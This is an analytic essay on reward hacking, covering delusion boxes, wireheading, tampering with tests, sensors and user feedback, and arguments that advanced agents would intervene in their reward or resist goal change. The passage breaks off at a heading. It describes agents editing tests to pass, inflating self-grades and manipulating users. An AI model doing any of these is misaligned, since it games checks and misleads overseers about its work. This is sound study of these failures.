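On the first route, the agent earns reward by changing the state of the world, for instance by pushing the diamond into the goal area. The designers want the agent to earn reward this way because the user benefits from the resulting state. On the second route, the agent changes the reward function, which raises its reward even if no object has moved.

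An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues as a means to something else, in this case reward. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Effects travel only in the direction of the diagram's arrows, so an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Otherwise, the agent either cannot influence it or cannot gain reward by doing so.

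If the reward settings were on a sealed computer that no action could affect, the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ would disappear. The agent would then have no instrumental goal to change the settings, even though it might do better with different ones.

A path in the diagram does not prove that the agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another. If an episode in the grid lasts just long enough for the agent to deliver the diamond, with no time to flip a switch and push in a rock as well, the path through Θ₂ is still there, but the agent would gain nothing by using it. Everitt and colleagues mention another exception, in which the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, so no change could improve on it. They therefore claim only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper. To show that it does have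 one, they need figures like those in the table, where tampering earns 3 and honest work earns 1.

Sometimes a thing can affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions. The agent's only possible reason to influence that thing is then to make it more informative. For example, suppose the cleaning robot has a lamp, and the ceiling camera works equally well in the dark. Switching on the lamp does not change the score directly, but it helps the robot see where the dirt is and clean better.

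A diagram's reliability depends on who draws it. If everyone has forgotten that the sealed computer has a network cable, the diagram will lack an arrow, and the test will rule out a goal that the agent could pursue. The test also assumes that the agent maximises observed reward. Many trained agents do not, as Leike and colleagues' reward-result gap shows, and they might leave an open path unused.

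### Fake diamonds

An agent can also take control of its reward by changing the inputs to its reward function. In a second version of the grid, Everitt and colleagues let the agent see only four cells, those above and to the right of it, and gave the reward function the same limited view. The reward function counts the diamonds in its most recent view of the goal area. If the agent steps on a certain cell, a fake diamond appears in this view and stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens.

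The agent earns most by adding four fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area. The reward function can then count up to four diamonds, although the grid contains only one. If the agent adds a fifth, all the fakes vanish and its view clears. The path runs

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

where O₂ is the view and Θᴼ₂ describes how the view relates to the real objects. The rule for counting diamonds stays exactly as the designers wrote it.

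This agent shares a sensor with the reward function, so the fakes also hide the real grid from the agent. This gives it some reason to keep the view accurate. That reason disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate sensors. A cleaning robot with its own camera can cover the ceiling camera that its reward function uses and still see where it is going, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

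### The delusion box

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered the extreme case, an agent that can choose everything it observes. According to an entry on the website LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to study what an ideal reasoner would do. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on that channel to train it.

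In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. All of the agent's observations pass through the box, which the agent can program to change them. The box initially leaves them unchanged. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary act in the world. Ring and Orseau then ask how four agents, all modelled on AIXI but with different aims, would use the box.

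The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace that reward with 1. Suppose it thinks that the box exists with probability p, and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if

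p > p·r̄ + (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure. Both estimates are biased against using the box, so the agent may start using it sooner.

The *goal-seeking agent* wants to reach a goal once, as early as possible, and it judges success from its observations alone. It can program the box to show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Each time step of delay halves the value of the goal. If reaching the goal in the world takes 20 steps and faking it takes 5, the box is worth trying when the probability that it works exceeds 2⁵⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 33,000.

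The *prediction-seeking agent* tries to predict its next observation correctly. It uses the box too, because the box produces a sequence that is easy to predict, while the real world is complicated enough that the agent will sometimes predict wrongly.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can, and it learns most from observations it did not expect. The box helps little because the agent wrote the box's program and can predict its output. Once the agent knows that its world contains a box, the box's output cannot rule out any more theories, but observations of the outside world still can. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box *consistently*, which leaves open the possibility of occasional use.

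All four agents care only about what they observe. The box works on the first three because it can supply exactly the observations they want. It does not work on the knowledge-seeker because an agent cannot surprise itself with a sequence it has written. A knowledge-seeker would still not be a good cleaner, since it would lose interest in the room once there was nothing left to learn there. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the knowledge-seeker's aims are very specialised and looks for a solution that would work for a wider variety of agents.

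Hibbard also remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau are open about this, and mostly call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. They assume the agent has explored enough to consider the box as probable as the argument requires. At this stage they also assume the agent cannot die, so it risks nothing by ignoring the world. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker applies to a version that already knows the true environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly but don't show that it would. The arguments are convincing about what each agent would want from a box within its reach, but they don't establish whether a real system could build one.

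The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to use the box to replace their view of the world, so they blind themselves to it. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to change only its reward, which amounts to wireheading. Ring and Orseau note that it can still reason and receive information from the world while its reward stays at 1.

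## Cases that fit both descriptions

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, which programs its delusion box to show a reward of 1 at every step, is a standard example of reward hijacking. But if its stated objective is "maximise your reward", the agent is also doing exactly what its designers told it to do. On that description, hijacking the reward is a form of literal goal satisfaction rather than a separate route to harm.

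### When the reward is the objective

*Superintelligence 12* reports that Bostrom classes wireheading as a perverse instantiation. He has in mind an AI whose goal is to maximise the discounted sum of all future reward. Danaher remarks in his IEET essay that programmers could easily write this goal into an AI, unlike "make people smile". Reinforcement learning ordinarily maximises the same quantity, so the objection isn't limited to one badly chosen goal.

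The objection that reward hijacking is just literal goal satisfaction depends on which instruction counts as the stated objective. For the cleaning robot, it could be the designers' rule about visible dirt or the number that the learning method favours, and hanging a cloth over the camera satisfies only the second. If the number is the objective, every hijacking is also literal satisfaction. Literal satisfaction can still occur without hijacking, as when the boat that circled the lagoon earned all its points from a working counter. On this view, hijacking is a special case of literal satisfaction, but it can still have its own causes and remedies. Defining literal satisfaction to require an intact reward process would separate the two without showing that the difference matters.

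An agent that has to learn its objective from reward poses a harder problem. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised version of such an agent and finds that it can never tell whether its goal is the reward signal or the state of the world that the signal reports. Suppose the robot has cleaned honestly for a year, and every clean floor has brought a score of 0. "People want a clean floor" and "people want the score to be 0" fit this history equally well. Covering the camera with the cloth for a day does not settle the question, because the floor is dirty, the score is 0, and the robot receives nothing further to show whether this was a success or a false reading. The agent may conclude that the reward itself was the goal, which gives it an incentive to intervene in how people provide the reward.

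The objection does not apply to agents that have no reward signal. For example, an AI whose goal is to put ten files in a folder cannot achieve it by changing a score. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the delusion box is precisely analogous to the rat experiments only for reinforcement learners, since other agents have no such signal.

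Even for agents with a reward signal, the same act can be a failure or a success, depending on what people want. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines an AI whose reward depends entirely on whether a human tester presses a button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the researchers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the same software behaving the same way is doing what the researchers want. Armstrong concludes that wireheading exists only relative to a desired goal. One commenter replied that the same is true of any gap between a measure and a goal. Hiding dirt in a cupboard, for example, is a success if the owner only wants the room to look tidy for guests. Since both routes depend on what people want, this dependence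 is no reason to reject the distinction between them.

### From the reward counter to the atmosphere

In a later post, *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong tried to set the limits of what counts as wireheading. He imagined a weather-controlling AI that is rewarded for raising air pressure, and described several ways it might earn that reward. The three middle columns below show what each method would do to the air and the instruments.

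| What the AI does | Barometer readings | Air at the barometers | Rest of the atmosphere | Armstrong's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its reward counter | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Wireheading |
| Alters the wire into the counter | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Wireheading |
| Threatens the people who decide what the wire carries | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Wireheading |
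| Sets all barometers to record high pressure | High | Unchanged | Unchanged | Wireheading |
| Builds a small dome round each barometer and pumps in air | High | High | Unchanged | Wireheading |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | High | High | High | Not clearly wireheading |

He changes his verdict between the domes and the carbon dioxide, but the domes already differ from the cases above them. A barometer inside a dome works perfectly, because the pressure around it really is high. The mistake is assuming that the air around a barometer resembles the air elsewhere. That assumption holds for the carbon dioxide, because pressure has risen everywhere. This case is literal satisfaction, since the reward reflects the pressure accurately and the fault is in the rule, which left out what people need to breathe.

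Armstrong attributes the change to size. Under his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the implicit goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" so that the channel no longer measures the goal. The counter, the wire, the officials and the air inside the domes are tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas carbon dioxide changes the world on the same scale as the goal. He accepts that the boundary is blurred, since the domes could grow and merge until one dome enclosed the planet, and pumping air into it would not be wireheading.

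A commenter disputed that this series is smooth, arguing that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may be true where barometers are far apart. But in a city with a barometer on every roof, an AI with the simple goal of raising the readings with few resources might build one dome over the whole city instead of thousands of small ones.

Using size as a test also gives odd results in other cases. Armstrong thinks the CoastRunners boat was probably not wireheading, because the agent was supposed to hit targets and its world contains little else. He would find the term more natural for an agent that earned a high score by going round in circles in SimCity, a game about developing a whole city. Yet the scoring program could be working correctly in both games. Narrowness partly measures how much of the task the agent has neglected, and an agent can neglect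 nearly all of it without interfering with the reward process.

### Three ways to draw the line

Everitt and colleagues separate the two routes by the conditions that designers rely on, such as the agent leaving the reward program alone. They concede that nobody can identify tampering with the reward function in a standard *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward in each state. In this model, the rocks-and-diamonds grid has a high-reward state in which the rock switch is set to +1 and two rocks lie in the goal area. Stepping on the switch to reach that state is an ordinary action, like opening a gate. Somebody has to add the information that the switches represent the reward function and that the designers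 expected the agent not to step on them.

They also concede that the categories overlap. Their paper excludes "gaming" from reward tampering at the start, but later describes input tampering as a variety of gaming in which the agent fools the reward function with a falsified input. The robot that puts a cloth over the camera fits both descriptions, because the counting program gives any picture without dirt the top score and the robot exploits this weakness by falsifying the picture. The robot that fills the cupboard also exploits a weakness, but it leaves the relationship between the room and the picture as the designers intended.

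Leo Gao separates the two routes by what the agent cares about. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* lists specification gaming, input tampering, reward function tampering and wireheading, by which Gao means direct interference with the reward signal. Gao describes specification gaming as "caring about the real world in the wrong way" and the other three as ways of not caring about it. The robot with the cloth can ignore the floor, but the one with the cupboard still needs the dirt to move. Gao therefore classes input tampering only as hijacking, while Everitt and colleagues place it in both categories.

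It is hard to find out what an agent cares about. Gao notes that an agent's reward function need not be the goal its policy has learned, so a change to the reward function does not show that the goal has changed. A simple learner may also repeat an action just because reward followed it before, in which case "caring" describes nothing in the machine. Gao also offers a structural distinction that does not depend on what the agent cares about. Specification gaming can happen even if the agent is separate from its environment, but tampering with the reward function or signal requires the agent to be part of the world it acts on. Input tampering requires only that the reward function cannot observe everything.

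A *counterfactual test* checks whether an act would still be rewarded, whatever its motive, if the reward came from a record that the act could not alter. For the cleaning robot, an investigator could recalculate the score from a second, hidden camera. The robot would then lose its reward for using the cloth but not for using the cupboard. For the weather AI, the record could be a barometer hidden at a random place. In every row of the table except the last, it would read normal unless it happened to be under a dome. The chance of its being under a dome would rise from almost nothing to certainty as the domes spread, so the test gives a degree of hijacking where Armstrong's definition gives an unclear answer.

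An investigator who applies the counterfactual test has to choose which record counts as untouched, and defend that choice, because the result depends on it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, for example, an agent can walk around the user, flip no switches and collect both rocks. This looks like literal satisfaction under the settings in force when the agent started, which give it a reward of 2 per step, but like hijacking under the settings the user would have installed, which give it −2. Everitt and colleagues face a similar choice when they design an agent to follow the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy. In their example, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, which selects the user's settings.

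In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), two fairly small language models graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without becoming correspondingly more accurate, particularly in summarising. When the grades did not affect the reward, the models inflated them less but were still somewhat overconfident. Comparing the two conditions helps separate inflation encouraged by the reward from misjudgement, which would look the same in the grades alone.

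### Tomatoes, tests and users

The three approaches agree about the cloth and the cupboard, apart from the overlap over inputs. They agree less about the cases below.

| Case | Designers' conditions | Gao's contrast | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent puts a bucket on its head so that dry tomatoes look watered | Input tampering, and also gaming | Not caring about the tomatoes, unless it mistakes the bucket for a sprinkler | Hijacking |
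| A coding agent edits the tests that grade it | Reward function tampering, if the designers expected the tests to stay fixed | Unclear | Hijacking, if the original tests were sound |
| A chatbot manipulates users into approving of it | Feedback tampering, if the designers excluded such influence | Unclear | Depends on who replaces the users |

The tomato example comes from one of DeepMind's gridworlds. The agent waters plants by walking over them, each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step, and the reward is the number of plants that *look* watered. When the agent stands on a cell containing a bucket, it sees every plant as watered and receives the maximum reward. DeepMind classifies this as reward gaming, alongside a small version of the boat race, but acknowledges that it is a slightly different form because the agent modifies its own observations. Under Everitt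 and colleagues' definition, it is input tampering, because the designers did not plan for the bucket and relied on the plants' appearance matching their actual condition.

DeepMind also asks how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters everything at once. This is a serious problem for Gao's contrast, because an agent that wanted healthy tomatoes and mistook the bucket for a sprinkler would behave exactly like one that wanted only a pleasing picture. A camera on a nearby post would show whether the object was a bucket or a sprinkler, but not which goal the agent had. The plants would stay wet with a sprinkler, but with the bucket about half of those wet at the start would be dry after 23 steps, and only about 5 per cent would still be wet after 100.

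Suppose developers train a coding agent to repair software and reward it when a set of automated tests passes. The agent changes a test so that the faulty program passes. Because the tests compute the agent's reward, this is tampering with the reward function if the developers assumed that the agent would leave the tests alone. Running a protected copy of the original tests exposes the change. If the agent instead writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, the program will also pass the protected copy. This is literal goal satisfaction, since the tests are intact but check too few inputs.

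The protected copy can also give a false alarm. If the agent corrected an error in the original test, the repaired program will fail the old test even though the agent did good work. The counterfactual test shows whether a score depends on a change to the scoring process, but not whether the change was improper. To judge that, an investigator still needs the designers' conditions, which vary with the job. Some programmers, for example, ask an agent to update the tests.

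Gao's contrast is hard to apply here because the agent's world consists largely of files, including the tests. An agent whose goal is for the tests to pass therefore has a goal about something in that world. When a user writes "make the tests pass" after training, the agent receives no reward, so there is no reward process to hijack, and editing the tests literally satisfies the request. The same edit can therefore be reward hijacking during training and literal goal satisfaction in use.

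The chatbot is the least clear of the three cases. Suppose its reward comes from users' ratings, and it learns to raise those ratings by flattering people or making them anxious about losing its help. When Everitt and colleagues count social media's suspected influence on users' emotions as tampering, they assume that the intended task is to show people useful content. If a company wanted only users' approval, its chatbot would resemble Armstrong's AI with the inspector, and the company would have no complaint, though users might, because they wanted good answers.

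A useful chatbot inevitably influences people. When it corrects a user's mistake, it changes the user's opinion, and its rating may rise as a result. Designers who want to count flattery as tampering, but not explanation, have to state which kinds of influence they accept. Requiring that "the agent does not corrupt the feedback" only restates the problem. Gao's contrast does not help much, because users are part of the real world, and one could call the change that flattery makes in them either wrong or irrelevant.

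The counterfactual test is harder to apply to a person than to a test file, because developers cannot keep a clean copy of a person. An investigator could instead ask people who never spoke to the chatbot to rate its answers. If they also prefer flattering answers, the ratings reward flattery even without manipulation, which suggests literal satisfaction. If they don't, the chatbot probably gained the user's approval by influencing that particular user. But strangers may lack information that the user has, and written flattery may sway them too. Asking how the user would have rated the answers before the conversation is no better, because someone who started with a false belief might have given a correct answer a low rating, and honest persuasion would then look like hijacking. Everitt and colleagues recognise a related drawback in their counterfactual agent, which may ignore a real correction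 if people would not have made it under the safe policy.

### Which uses survive

One commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* doubted that the distinction has any purpose, since the remedy for both problems is a reward function that matches people's real goals. Another replied that different failures may need different remedies. The coding agent case supports this reply, because more varied tests would catch a program that only recognises the old inputs but would not stop an agent that can rewrite the new tests too. The distinction is therefore still useful for locating a fault, provided that the investigator states which record counts as untouched.

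In the comments under Gao's post, one commenter proposed grouping all kinds of tampering together, because an AI that judged plans by how much rubbish its current model predicts would see no benefit in breaking the camera, changing the reward function or altering the signal. Another replied that nothing guarantees this, since the AI's current way of valuing outcomes might itself favour tampering. Even if the proposal prevented every kind of hijacking, it would not stop the AI from satisfying its goal literally by hiding rubbish in the cupboard, if it valued only the absence of *visible* rubbish.

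The two routes are much less safe as exclusive categories for counting incidents. A survey that follows DeepMind would record the bucket case as gaming, and one that follows Gao would record it as tampering, so their totals could differ even if the systems did the same things. Surveys could avoid this by recording which part of the reward process the agent changed, if any. They would also avoid inferring an agent's motives from the route it took, which is the least reliable use of the distinction because the agent under the bucket may have wanted to water the tomatoes.

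## What each route requires of the AI and its surroundings

An agent that reaches the cell where it puts a bucket on its head receives the same reward whether it wandered there or planned to go there, but the two cases require very different abilities. On either route, an agent can stumble on a harmful shortcut with almost no understanding of what it is doing. To plan one, it has to predict what the shortcut will do, and to plan a hijacking, it also has to know something about where its reward comes from.

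### Stumbling and planning

*MONA* (2025), a paper about preventing multi-step reward hacking, describes a small grid environment called Camera Dropbox. The agent's job is to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns one point for every box, so its best strategy is to block the camera with a box and then push all the boxes into the hole. With two boxes, an agent earns 1 if it leaves the camera alone and 2 if it blocks it. A second score, which the agent never sees, gives a point for the first box and subtracts one for each later box, so blocking the camera lowers this score from 1 to 0. The camera only ends the episode and does not compute the reward, but the agent still gains by blinding a sensor, as in ordinary input tampering.

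Most of these grids are only four cells wide, so an agent that moves at random can block the camera by accident, without any concept of a camera. If it then earns an extra point for an extra box, training makes the moves that led to that point more likely. The CoastRunners boat needed no more understanding than this to learn to circle the lagoon.

Random trial and error is much less likely to find a long shortcut than a short one. Suppose an agent has four possible moves and only one sequence works. Random play finds a five-move sequence about once in 1,000 attempts (4⁵ = 1,024), a ten-move sequence about once in a million and a twenty-move sequence about once in a trillion. Partial rewards make the search much easier. Every target the boat hit earned points, so it could learn its route one target at a time. A cloth over half the camera's view hides roughly half the dirt, so it also earns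 a partial reward. But a half-finished edit to the counting program probably earns nothing and may crash the program. Trial and error therefore tends to find literal satisfaction and crude sensor tricks sooner than it finds changes to software.

An agent with a good world model doesn't need to find a twenty-move sequence by luck, because it can compare such sequences in its predictions and carry out only the best one. Language models fall between this agent and one that explores at random. They are trained on text about tests and grading scripts before reinforcement learning begins, so even their early attempts at a coding task are far from random. A language model might edit a test file because it has predicted the effect on its score, or because its training data includes examples of programmers editing test files.

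### The four requirements

The table lists what an AI needs to plan each kind of exploit. An AI that finds one by accident needs only the access and a training method that strengthens whatever behavior earned reward.

| Requirement | Literal satisfaction | Input tampering | Reward function tampering | Feedback tampering | Wireheading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What raises the score and, at large scale, who might object | What the sensor will show after a change | What an edit to the scoring program will do | How people judge, and how their judgements shape the rule | How a device stores or carries the signal |
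| Self-model | Nothing about reward; at large scale, that people can switch it off | That its reward depends on this sensor | That this program computes its reward | That these people or data shape its reward | That its reward is the number in this place |
| Access | The things the objective measures | The sensor or its surroundings | A way to change the program | Contact with the people, or a way to alter the data | A way to change the memory cell or wire |
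| Motive | Achieving the stated objective | Higher observed reward | Higher observed reward under the changed rule | Higher observed reward under the rule that people then teach | Higher observed reward |

Literal satisfaction on a small scale requires only a modest world model. To fill the cupboard deliberately, the cleaning robot has to predict that dirt behind a closed door will not appear in the picture. Armstrong's weather-controlling AI would need far more knowledge to fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. This would take long enough for people to notice and try to stop it, so the AI would probably fail unless it could predict what they would object to and when. An AI that can predict this knows that people do not want the result. Large-scale literal satisfaction is therefore more likely to come from an AI that understands people's wishes but does not act on them than from one that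 has misread its instructions.

Such an AI also needs a partial self-model, because it has to recognise that people could switch it off. It does not need to know that it has a reward. An AI that has the goal of raising air pressure but has never received a reward could make the same plan.

To plan a hijacking, an AI has to represent that something in the world produces its reward and that its own actions can reach that thing. A robot may know where the ceiling camera is but never think of covering it, because it has not connected the camera with its score. Another robot may know that a computer in a locked building calculates its score but have no way to get in. The AI's beliefs matter as well as the facts, since an agent that has never considered that something like Ring and Orseau's delusion box might exist has no reason to look for one.

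The four kinds of hijacking also require different amounts of self-knowledge. A robot that has learned to expect a high score after an empty picture might cover its camera to produce one. It needs to link pictures to reward, but it doesn't need to know that it is a machine with a scoring program. Planning an edit to that program or to the memory cell requires more self-knowledge, because the robot's ordinary experience of floors and dirt doesn't reveal that either exists.

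The table lists the usual motives, but an AI could interfere with its reward process without wanting reward. An AI that wanted to keep its present goal, such as tidying rooms, might take control of that process to stop training from changing the goal, and it might leave its score unchanged.

### Agents inside their own environment

Textbooks on reinforcement learning usually draw the agent and its environment as two separate boxes that exchange only actions, observations and rewards. In this picture, the agent can change things in the environment but not how the environment turns them into reward. If the picture were accurate, an agent could never hijack its reward.

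An AI that cannot change how it is rewarded could still satisfy an objective literally. For example, a chess program might earn a point for every piece it captures, because its designers assumed that capturing pieces leads to winning. The program might then avoid checkmate while its opponent still had pawns to take. It can only make legal moves, and none of them changes the rule for counting captures. It can still exploit the rule, because that requires only the ability to do what the rule rewards.

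Real agents are *embedded*, meaning they are part of the world they act on. The computer that calculates a robot's reward sits in a building, uses electricity and is maintained by people. A robot that can move through the building to reach a broom can in principle reach that computer too. Embedding therefore makes reward hijacking possible, because the agent's actions might affect the process that produces its reward.

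Being embedded does not guarantee access, however. The chess program also runs on a physical computer, but its moves give it almost no influence over that computer. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen considers how such a program could find out whether people outside the game control its reward. It would have to choose pawn moves that somehow sent them a message. A coding agent has much more access if it can run commands on the machine where its tests are stored. Designers can also create a link unintentionally, as in *Super Mario World*.

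Permission to read the reward process has different effects from permission to change it. A coding agent that can read its tests can more easily write a program that only recognises the test inputs, which is literal satisfaction. The agent can hijack the reward by weakening a test so that a faulty program passes, but only if it has permission to write to the test file or can get around the restriction.

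### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

An AI needs access and knowledge to hijack its reward, but it also needs a reason. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner will usually find one, even if people give it perfectly accurate rewards.

Their example removes the usual difficulty of writing a good objective. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. People point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody has a complete program for the real world to give the agent, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

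The agent can explain its past rewards with at least two hypotheses. The *distal* hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis, named for being closer to the agent in the chain of causes, is that its reward equals the number the camera records. People want the agent to act on the distal hypothesis, because the only way to raise the number on the box is to improve the world. An agent that acts on the proximal hypothesis could hold up a card with a 1 on it to the camera.

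Experience does not separate the two hypotheses as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. If the box has shown 0.4, 0.5 and 0.45, the camera has seen 0.4, 0.5 and 0.45. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows what follows:

P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = [P(data | proximal) / P(data | distal)] × [P(proximal) / P(distal)]

Both hypotheses predict the past rewards equally well, so the ratio in the first pair of brackets is 1. The agent's relative confidence in the two hypotheses stays the same no matter how many rewards it receives.

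One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested giving the agent examples in which paper covers the box, and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that people would need a way to mark them, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward equals the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis fits the new data as well as the distal hypothesis does, but it is a little more complicated. Cohen thought it worth investigating whether people could add enough complications to make an agent dismiss every proximal hypothesis.

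### The assumptions

The argument that two equally good hypotheses lead to tampering needs four assumptions. The first is that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would. Cohen defends this with the example of an agent playing a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to use its early attempts at each game to work out what earns points and its later attempts to earn them. An agent that could not form such hypotheses would do badly at many kinds of valuable work.

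Next, the agent has to plan rationally under uncertainty and understand when information is worth the effort of getting it. An easy test of two hypotheses is sensible if both are plausible and the agent will be acting for a long time, but it is a waste of effort if one is a billion times more likely than the other and only five rewards remain. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that reason this way, though he does not claim that every advanced agent must, since he has designed one in theory that does not.

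The agent must also lack a strong initial bias towards the distal hypothesis. The surroundings matter most for this condition. Cohen thinks a chess program would have such a bias, because "I get reward when I win at chess" is a much simpler idea than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess and rewards me when it records a win". An agent that works in the real world already has to understand computers and cameras for its job, so the hypothesis that its reward comes through a camera adds very little complexity.

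The remaining assumption is that the agent can run a test and would lose little by doing so. The agent could put a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The paper does not change the box, so even an agent that believes the distal hypothesis expects to lose almost nothing by trying.

A simplified calculation shows how these assumptions work together. Let q be the probability the agent gives to the proximal hypothesis, T the number of rewards still to come, r̄ the average reward for honest work and c the cost of a test. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can replace r̄ with 1 from then on. The test is worthwhile if

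q × T × (1 − r̄) > c

Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.9, the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of only 1 per cent, and testing it means giving up one full reward. The expected gain is 0.001 per step, so the test is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than 1,000 future rewards. If the probability were one in a billion, the agent would have to care about more than ten billion. This calculation leaves out the risk that people will notice the test and switch the agent off, which could be by far the largest downside.

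If the paper shows 1 and the box shows 0.4, the agent receives a reward of 1. The distal hypothesis predicted 0.4, so the agent abandons it. No experiment could refute the proximal hypothesis in the same way, because the number the camera records does determine the reward. The agent now has a motive for input tampering because it reasoned well from the evidence.

The sheet-of-paper test cannot distinguish "the number the camera sees" from "the number on the wire" as explanations of the reward, because both predict a reward of 1. An agent that tested those two and settled on the wire would have a reason to tamper with the signal. An agent that settled on the camera would not. Cohen adds that this second agent would see no particular value in altering its own code either, since that would not change what the camera sees. The kind of hijacking an agent prefers may therefore depend on which explanation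 it settles on after experimenting.

Cohen and his co-authors also assume that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do anything that theory does not rule out, and that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible. They need these two assumptions to argue that tampering leads to a contest with people over resources, but an agent could tamper by covering a camera even if both were false. In their popular account for The Decoder, an AI news site, they say that, under their assumptions, any reinforcement learner that can intervene in its own feedback would have the same flaw.

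The argument applies most directly to an agent that keeps receiving rewards and revising its goal to fit them. It does not cover many current systems. A language model that has finished training, for example, usually receives no reward, so it cannot compare the number on a sheet of paper with the reward that follows.

### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people were wrong to assume that reinforcement learning produces agents that desire reward. He was discussing a common family of methods that adjust a policy directly after each reward. In these methods, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but it doesn't give the agent a desire for reward.

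In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens responses such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". Later the robot becomes intelligent enough to understand what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons, and it would then collect less rubbish. If the robot cares about collecting rubbish, it therefore has a reason not to press the button.

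Turner also rejected the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but people do not devote their lives to spreading their genes. If the goal in a training environment is always red, selecting agents that get reward also selects agents that go to red things. High reward during training therefore does not show whether an agent is pursuing reward or red things.

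This objection concerns the motive for planned hijacking, not the risk that an AI stumbles on it by chance. Turner accepted that a robot that hit the button by chance early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot could understand the consequences of pressing it. Greater understanding makes hijacking more attractive to the agent with the magic box, but on Turner's account it makes hijacking less attractive to a robot that wants to collect rubbish.

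Cohen replied that an agent can win at chess without trying to get reward, but cannot master a series of unfamiliar games that way. If points are the only evidence of what counts as success, a successful agent has to treat them as evidence, work out what causes them and do that. Once it found that this strategy worked, it would have reason to try it elsewhere. Cohen thought Turner had shown that an agent would probably consider the distal hypothesis, and had mistaken this for proof that it would consider nothing else.

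Critics of Cohen's reply separated knowing about reward from wanting it. One imagined a monk who knows a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because he does not want to become someone who lives for the drug. The monk understands reward well without making it his goal. Cohen thought comparisons with people prove little, because people are born with instincts and do not get all their goals from reinforcement. He also argued that if an agent is trying to get reward, we can work out what it is likely to do without knowing why.

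Another critic answered that the reasons matter when cheating becomes possible. Someone who loves video games may try very hard to get a high score but have no interest in getting one by editing the game's memory. Such a player is maximising the score that honest play would have earned. During honest play, this looks the same as maximising the displayed score, so the disagreement is about what an agent does when it can raise the displayed score by cheating.

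Cohen's case is strongest for tasks in which reward is the agent's only guide to what people want. It is weaker when the agent can already learn what success means from instructions, examples or earlier training, because it then relies less on reward to infer its goal. Turner's case is strongest for an agent that forms its goals before it knows that reward exists, as his robot does. He later acknowledged that language models do not fit this description, because they learn what "reward" means from human text before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. By 2025 he considered direct pursuit of reward more likely than he had in 2022, but he still maintained that most observed "reward hacking" consisted of unintended solutions to tasks rather than pursuit of the reward signal for its own sake.

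### Measuring reward-seeking

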